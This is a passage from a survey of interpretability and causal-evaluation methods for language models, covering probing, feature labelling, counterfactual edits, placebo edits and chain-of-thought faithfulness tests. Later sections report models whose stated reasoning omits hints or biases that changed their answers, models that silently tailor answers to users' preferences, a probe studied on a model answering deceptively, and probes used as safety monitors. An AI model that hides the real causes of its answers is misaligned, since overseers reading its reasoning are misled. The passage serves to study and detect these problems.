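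*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike language. The task gives each word a single fixed answer, so a lookup table would solve it, whereas in real language a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb. Other researchers compare the probe with one trained on a network with random weights. These controls help show whether the information comes from the model or from the probe, but they don't test whether the model uses it.

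### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. They trained a linear probe for an attribute and deleted the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

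The model was BERT, which predicts words from their context. The table shows some of the results for its last layer, in per cent.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unaltered | After random removal | After removing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
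| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions did. Information about where phrases start was easy to read from the activations, but removing it slightly improved prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used that information. Across the six attributes they studied, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt prediction (0.085), though six is a small sample.

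The last row is less informative than it looks, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions to erase grammatical relations, and deleting as many at random damaged word prediction almost as badly. The result for phrases also depends on the setting. For the results in the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with less than half a point for random directions.

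Later work confirmed that the removal method was too imprecise. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase an attribute in a single step and raised the concern that dozens of rounds of deletion damage more than the target attribute. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that the original procedure makes random changes to the activations as it removes the target, and that LEACE and a simpler alternative, mean projection, are more precise.

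### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A probe can find only attributes that someone thought to label. Researchers who want a more open-ended inventory could look at single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to split activations into cleaner parts. It rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant,

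where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x while keeping nearly all the z values at zero. An autoencoder may have 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at any one token.

Nobody can name so many features by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical automatic procedure. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed another language model 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked and asked it what the excerpts had in common. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

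Researchers usually check a label by measuring how well it predicts activation. In *simulation* scoring, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In *detection*, the language model uses the label to predict which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the activating ones. Of the scores they compared, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the labels (a rank correlation of 0.69). All three methods test only how well a label predicts when a feature is active, so they don't show what the feature does.

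### Testing labels by intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels both ways. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these labels from the about 0.6% of neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

In the *observational mode*, they wrote sentences containing words that fit each label and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron, and the label covered 50% of the words that activated it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another.

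The high simulation scores came from the choice of test excerpts. Each score used five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is half wrong, but five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the score can still be perfect.

In the *intervention mode*, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons carry the concept in their label. One test gives the model "The year after 2023 is" but replaces the neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The tasks included unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about the same effect as neurons chosen at random. Only the labels about numbers did better than chance.

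A third group, neurons whose activations correlated well with the relevant words in the test inputs, had much larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The correlations were thus useful for finding causes, but GPT-4's labels lost much of that information. Single neurons may also have been the wrong unit to label, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

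### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Labels for autoencoder features have a similar gap, even though the features were meant to be a better unit of analysis. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model write words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, and share only that a word about reputation is likely to come next. They labeled such features by their effects. They turned each feature up, had a language model describe how the output changed, and measured how much easier that description was to guess after reading the altered text.

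Across features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, these intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores belong to different labels for the same feature, so the correlation shows that features whose activating texts are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe. It doesn't show that labels that are better at predicting activation are worse at predicting effects.

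In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) scored each label on how well it predicted a feature's activation and its effects on the model's output. Labels based on activating texts usually predicted activation better, and labels based on outputs usually predicted effects better, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of label generally worked best. One feature was active in sentences about business competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

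Labelling has improved since then. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes one label for what activates a feature and another for what the feature promotes, tests both, and revises them for up to ten rounds. The agent scored 66.7% on describing a feature's effects, compared with 27.8% for one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods, but it used about 150 times as many tokens per feature.

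Liu and colleagues then compared the two labels for 215 features where both labels had passed their tests. The labels expressed different concepts for 70.7% of the features, though most of these pairs were closely related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so someone who knew only the label "tourism" would not be badly misled. Liu and colleagues found no established connection between the labels for 7% of the features. One of these features responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", which would be hard to guess from the texts that activate it.

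### Finding the features that change an output

Explaining one behaviour requires identifying the features responsible for it, whereas a label only describes a feature in general. Guo and colleagues tested how well correlations identify the responsible features in four language models. Recorded activations can show how the output changes along the directions in which those activations vary, but not along others. An intervention can push the activation in a new direction, and Guo and colleagues proved that recordings alone then can't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative without further assumptions about how the network responds.

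In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a correlational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues recommend instead computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each internal number changes, and multiplying it by the planned edit. When deleting a feature had any effect, this method predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a probe. The probe did worse than chance partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe read only the last token, where many of the features are never active. But the gradient predictions were usually far off when the researchers pushed features to five times their highest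 recorded activation.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP could find the important features. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small network, to tell positive from negative film reviews using autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. To measure the features' real effects, they deleted features or turned them up inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in how likely it was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

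For the small network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed much less with the effects of turning features up. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the small network, and it had no reliable correlation with the direction. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about the model. SHAP's scores could still be accurate for the probe, which is what SHAP was explaining, because the probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses.

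Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment. In some pairs they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and in others they deleted the one emotional word. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

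The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. The researchers read the activations at the last token, and the inserted clauses came at the end of the sentence, where they would affect that token most directly. The deleted words could be anywhere in the sentence. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same word in the same place.

A probe can find a direction that a model uses, while the autoencoder features closest to that direction have much less effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a version of Gemma 2 9B instructed to answer "true" or "false" deceptively. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed 18% of the answers, so the model uses something along it. Removing the 16 autoencoder features closest to that direction changed only 6%, compared with about 1% for 16 random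 features. Ranking features by how strongly they fire, as well as by direction, identified 16 features whose removal changed 18%.

The changes did not make the model honest. Removing 16 features important to both the probe and the model changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. These features influence which answer the model gives, but the test does not show that they control deception.

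### When detection is enough

Many uses of probes don't require a causal claim. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests needs a probe that classifies requests correctly, whether or not the model's later layers use the information the probe detects. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that they match or beat small language models used as monitors, with orders of magnitude less computation. The paper suggests using probes to filter all traffic and sending the doubtful cases to a larger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how probes have developed from a diagnostic technique into safety monitors of this kind.

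Labels and correlation scores can likewise narrow thousands of features to a few worth testing in an experiment. Despite their criticism, Guo and colleagues recommend both for finding candidates.

To be useful, a detector has to beat simpler ones. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for false statements with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its words. Confidence was the better detector in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, although a probe can work before the model has written anything. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the apparent advantage of probes built on autoencoder features disappeared against stronger baselines, and that the features worked poorly when the data changed. Any detector that relies on a correlation risks failing when the data changes. For example, a probe that has learned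 the usual wording of dangerous requests may miss one in a new style, and its accuracy on the old data would not reveal this weakness.

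## How can edits to the input isolate the effect of one attribute?

Researchers can test many causal claims about a model without looking at its activations. They make a counterfactual edit, which changes one attribute of an input and leaves the rest as it was, and then run the model again. Erasing a hospital watermark from an X-ray is a simple example. Attributes of text, such as length, tone or a patient's gender, are harder to change separately because almost any rewrite changes something else as well.

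Reward models illustrate the problem. A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, which tend to learn whatever the reward model favours. A common complaint is that reward models favour length. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), they often score long answers highly whether or not the answers are helpful.

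Much of the evidence for length bias in reward models is correlational. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures length bias as the rank correlation between length and reward, which was 0.37 for one model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sorts answers into bands by length and plots the average reward in each band. A reward model that ignores length could still score high on both measures.

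Suppose a reward model gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, and a researcher scores 200 answers with it.

| Answers | Number | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Short | 100 | 30 | 0.6 |

Long answers score 1.0 higher on average, but padding a short answer would not change its score. Correctness is a confounder here. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that grade mathematical reasoning and isolates the effect of length by holding correctness fixed. In ordinary conversation, long answers may also differ from short ones in detail, layout and tone. An edit compares two versions of the same answer, so researchers don't need to list every such confounder.

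### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use the average treatment effect, introduced earlier for patterns in a layer, to measure how a reward model responds to an attribute. Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in W, and R(X, Y) is the reward for answer Y to prompt X. Then

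ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

The naive estimate is the average reward of answers with the attribute minus the average reward of answers without it. In the example, this estimate is 1.0 and the average treatment effect is 0.

A researcher can also average the effect over only the answers that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it, and the results may differ. Adding an explanation to a one-word answer might raise its score a lot, while cutting a paragraph from a long essay might barely change its score. A developer who worries that a chatbot will learn to pad its short answers needs the average over short answers.

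### Why RATE rewrites each answer twice

No dataset contains both Y(1) and Y(0), so the missing version has to be written. Reber and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write it in their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

1. Label each answer in a dataset by whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the answer so that it has the opposite value, and to change nothing else.
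3. Ask the language model to rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over the dataset.

The estimate leaves out the original answer's score because language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. One of the reviews was full of typos.

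| Version | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars…" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars…" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but this difference comes from the original's typos, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked, and not from starting with a vowel. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of starting with a vowel, which is 0.

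The errors cancel under two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The other is that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the unintended changes and one for everything else, with no interaction between them. If a(W) is the part that depends on the attribute and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and e is the average contribution of the unintended changes, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

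[a(1) + e] − [a(0) + e] = a(1) − a(0),

which is the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues proved that under these assumptions RATE is right on average and approaches the true effect as the dataset grows.

The first assumption is plausible for typos, but it can fail. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". A positive rewrite would not contain that kind of awkwardness, so the awkwardness would not cancel out. Length is also difficult, because making a text longer or shorter means adding or removing content. RATE counts the added content as part of the effect of length, which may not be what critics of length bias mean.

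Other researchers handle imperfect rewrites differently. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains a separate component to capture the changes that different kinds of rewrite share, then leaves this component out when correcting the reward model. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models used as judges, treats unintended changes as error terms in the calculation. According to its analysis, a check on the rewrites can miss some errors as long as the remaining errors are small compared with the intended change.

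### How much of length bias survives

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on problems where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the vowel experiment, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

Another experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model to estimate the effect of a review's length on its score. About 9,000 film reviews were resampled to make length and sentiment increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so its true response to length could not have changed. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate was close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's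 estimate remained steady.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The developers of one model had tried to remove biases, including length bias, from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, they reduced these biases less than the naive comparison suggested, and they may have made the model penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

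Some of the published examples help show where the difference comes from. In one, a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, a longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.163. Most of the apparent benefit of length came from corrected capital letters and proper list formatting, which the shortened version kept. Across the eight randomly chosen length examples for this dataset, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two.

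Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect. In the list of advantages, the shortened version still explains points that the original only named, so the two rewrites may differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite did. Part of the drop in the estimate could come from this smaller contrast. The tests with known answers don't settle whether it does, because GPT-4o fixes typos in both directions, which satisfies the first assumption almost automatically. There is strong evidence that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but weaker evidence of how much bias remains.

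### Placebo edits

RATE removes unintended changes that push the reward the same way on average. But almost any change in wording may also change a model's answer, in no particular direction. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. When they swapped words such as "he" and "she", a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions.

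This result does not by itself show gender bias. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate for gender swaps. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, a small but statistically significant difference.

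The paraphrase is a placebo edit, which measures how much the output changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not. It is needed because every edit to a text is a compound treatment, one that changes several things at once. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens, how common they are, and how they combine with the words around them. Changing only the pronouns might have a different effect. The effect of gender on the output therefore has no single value until someone specifies the wording or averages over several wordings. The swap did cause the answers to change, but without a placebo the experiment doesn't show that gender was the reason.

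The placebo also has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the rate of changed answers to one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore instructed the paraphrasing model to match the edit's share of changed tokens as closely as it could. A mismatch would make the edit look too harmless if the placebo changed much more text, or too harmful if it changed much less.

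Yang and colleagues then revisited a benchmark paper. MedPerturb had reported that clinical models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. They used 100 patient descriptions and three questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They tried four edits on two models and compared each with its placebo on five measures, making 120 tests in all. After correction for the number of tests, 5 were significant. All 5 involved the smaller model and "colourful" language, with exclamations and words like "really", and none involved gender.

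A common precaution is to remove the randomness from the model's choice of words. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this and attributes the remaining differences to the phrase it added about the patient. But a model with no randomness can still be sensitive to irrelevant wording. Yang and colleagues tested for this by comparing the effects of their edits with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged prompt and with the effect of a paraphrase. The edit's effect exceeded the variation between runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

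Comparing an edit with a placebo could in principle be too strict a test to detect real effects. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender terms and asked the models whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far more than with a paraphrase. Their method can therefore detect a large effect, but this is little evidence that it can detect small ones. Tests on 100 descriptions have limited power, and a paraphrase of a medical case may accidentally change its meaning, which would make the placebo too strong. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude only that they could not distinguish the effect of gender from that of wording, not that gender has no effect. The same caution applies when researchers use edits to check the reasons a model states for its answers.

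### Which way the answers change

The share of changed answers can also hide a bias because it ignores direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes the urgency rating of 150 patients in 1,000, raising it for 75 and lowering it for 75. Changing the same patients from male to female in the text also changes 150 ratings, but raises 30 and lowers 120. Both edits change 15% of the ratings, but the second puts women at a disadvantage.

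Yang and colleagues tested for direction with short professional biographies of professors and nurses. They asked a model which of the two professions each person had, then swapped the gender and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse"). They fitted the equation

change in log-odds = β × d + noise,

where d is 1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Effects of wording that are unrelated to direction tend to average out, while a consistent bias appears in β.

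For the model Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, so making a biography female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. With 4,472 biographies, chance could not plausibly explain this. But the gender swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so a shift of half a unit changed the answer only when the odds were already nearly even. The bias therefore has little practical effect on this easy task, but the same shift could matter more in decisions where the odds are often close to even.

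This result also limits what we can conclude from the MedPerturb experiment. Its 120 tests measured how much the outputs changed or how well they agreed, not which gender gained, so they could have missed a small, consistent bias like the one in the biographies. Yang and colleagues did look at individual demographic groups in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Some raw effects reached a full unit of log-odds, but none of the 14 comparisons was distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. They used different models from the original study, so that study's findings about its own model may still be right.

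Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found that how often a model's emergency triage ratings changed with the patient's gender could differ sharply from how strongly those changes favored one gender. They built 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and asked five models to rate each case's urgency. Nemotron-3-Super rated the two cases differently in 43.8% of pairs, but the woman received the less urgent rating slightly less often than the man (a ratio of 0.92). DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them differently in only 12.0% of pairs, but the woman received the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man.

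Young and Matthews did not use paraphrases as placebos, but one of their other conditions gives a rough idea of the noise. They removed the name, age and gender from every case, which should leave the two versions in a pair almost identical. DeepSeek still rated 11.9% of the pairs differently, equally often in each direction. The 12.0% it showed in the main experiment may therefore be mostly instability, and the imbalance in direction there is much better evidence of bias. The comparison is imperfect because removing a patient's age also makes the case harder to judge.

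They also separated the two parts of their compound edit by changing the gender but keeping the name. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.57, so the gender word had a directional effect by itself. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, had a ratio of 1.34 when both the name and the gender changed, but 1.00 when only the gender did. An auditor who tested only the combined edit would have seen the same kind of bias in both models and missed that its causes differed.

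### Ranking explanation methods against measured effects

Once researchers have measured the effect of an edit, they can use that measurement to check other explanation methods. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* benchmark for this purpose from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

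For a model f that predicts a review's star rating, the measured effect of one edit is

f(edited review) − f(original review).

Averaging the change in a model's prediction over reviews gives the aspect's overall effect. For a version of BERT, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's own ratings. The same change in service raised the model's prediction by 1.42 stars and people's ratings by 0.98. An explanation method's error is the distance between the effect it estimates and the measured effect.

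The methods included the naive difference between averages, a version of SHAP for concepts, and the repeated deletion procedure from amnesic probing. Most did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's predictions for the two reviews. The deletion procedure matched the baseline at estimating the direction of effects. Methods that use the model's internals therefore had no general advantage over matching similar texts.

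Human edits are expensive and change several things at once. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with texts from an artificial process whose causes the researchers specified. In its dataset of job applications, for example, equations determine how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting attributes, a template and some details about the person. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one attribute, recalculate any others that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same template and details.

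Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models and three datasets. The best method for explaining individual predictions again used matching, but with a model trained on the task to judge which texts were similar. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual gave an error of 0.55 and the right order 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. That approach had beaten matching on CEBaB, but they argue that CEBaB rewarded language models for editing text the way people do.

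LIBERTy may favour matching, since the matched texts come from the same artificial process as the benchmark's right answers. It also counts the model's response to education as part of the effect of gender if changing an applicant's gender changes the education described in the statement. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model treats equally qualified applicants differently should hold education fixed, so a method that ranks well on LIBERTy may not be the best one for that question.

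Edits can also test explanations written in ordinary language. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, started with pairs of answers and asked for attributes that explained why a reward model preferred one to the other. To test an attribute, they added it to the answer with the lower score and removed it from the answer with the higher score. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell. Explanations by GPT-4o passed 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model, compared with 19–23% for attributes chosen from a fixed list. Smaller language models that they trained on the results of such edits reached 38–48%. Requiring both changes gives some protection against an editor that improves every answer, because such an editor would raise the higher score when the explanation predicts a fall.

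## Are the reasons a model states the ones that moved it?

A language model can explain its output in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This explanation is more text from the same model, so it is a hypothesis about what caused the output. Researchers can test it with edits, as they test one model's explanation of another.

Psychologists have found similar problems with people's accounts of themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that people often infer the reasons for their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes such behaviour. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) cites a later experiment in which people chose a face and then received one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest justified a choice they had never made.

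*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, its internal features suggested that it relied partly on a memorised pattern for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". But it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one when asked how it had found the answer. Textbooks explain addition that way, so the model may have learned the description separately from the method.

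### Planting a hint

The most common test of a model's stated reasons works as follows.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Apart from random variation, the hint caused the switch, so researchers know one cause that a complete explanation would include.

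Miles Turpin and others (2023) made this kind of test well known. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answers.

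Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer, mention hints more often than other models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square beside the correct answers to some example questions and beside one option in the final question. When the square changed the answer, the best model without such training mentioned it 3% of the time, while reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models and six kinds of hint, and concluded that how often a model mentions a hint varies with its architecture, its training and the hint.

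Models that work as agents also read emails, notes and web pages, so a hint can reach them without the user typing it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 reasoning models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of which side the user preferred. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a software tool, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference.

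All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers counted answers. They counted an answer as following the preference if it took the preferred side and the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. Each question had two sides, so some answers would match by chance, and the model would then be right not to mention the preference. Chance matches would make up a larger share of the counted answers where the evidence had less influence, and answers matched the preference 58% of the time when the user stated it but 43% when the model had to infer it from a tool's output.

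### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list every influence. In their experiments with three small models, the planted-hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced that reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so much of the reasoning was contributing to the answers.

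They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint that the answer is B may lead a model to write arguments for B, which then lead it to answer B. The arguments do cause the answer, but a reader can't tell from them that the model would have argued for something else without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is weaker. They generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that a single response omits the hint for lack of space. But a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each response would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. At that rate, an overseer who reads only one response would see no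 mention of the hint 87% of the time.

### Biases that models don't mention

Planted hints are artificial, and a bank would also want to know what influences its model on ordinary applications. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such influences. They call an attribute an unverbalised bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but seldom appears in the model's stated reasons. The shift need not be unfair. The search has five main steps.

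1. Sort the applications into 10 groups of similar texts and show three from each group to a language model, which proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It does not see any decisions.
2. For each attribute, have a language model write two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it.
3. Run the model under test on both versions.
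4. Drop the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision differs.
5. Use McNemar's test to check whether the differing decisions favour one version.

McNemar's test ignores pairs where the model makes the same decision twice. Let b be the number of pairs where it accepts only the version with the attribute, and c the number where it accepts only the version without. The usual statistic is

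(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose b is 100 and c is 60 among 1,000 pairs. The statistic is 10, a value that chance alone would reach or exceed less than 0.2% of the time. The acceptance rates differ by (100 − 60)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

The test depends on direction, like the comparison of men's and women's triage ratings, so the noise that placebo edits measure affects it less. If irrelevant changes in wording added 50 flips in each direction, b − c would still be 40, but the statistic would fall to about 6. Such noise therefore makes a real bias harder to detect but seldom creates a false one. A side effect that always pushes the same way could still create a false bias, for example if the versions with female names also sounded warmer. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to look for such side effects and discarded 42% of the proposed attributes, though they acknowledge that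 some flawed edits may have passed.

The search covered seven models and three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. It found effects of about 3 to 5 points in hiring and 1.5 to 6 points in the other tasks. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found attributes that an auditor might not have thought to test. One model favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that didn't require Spanish, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

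In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed with the applicant's religion.

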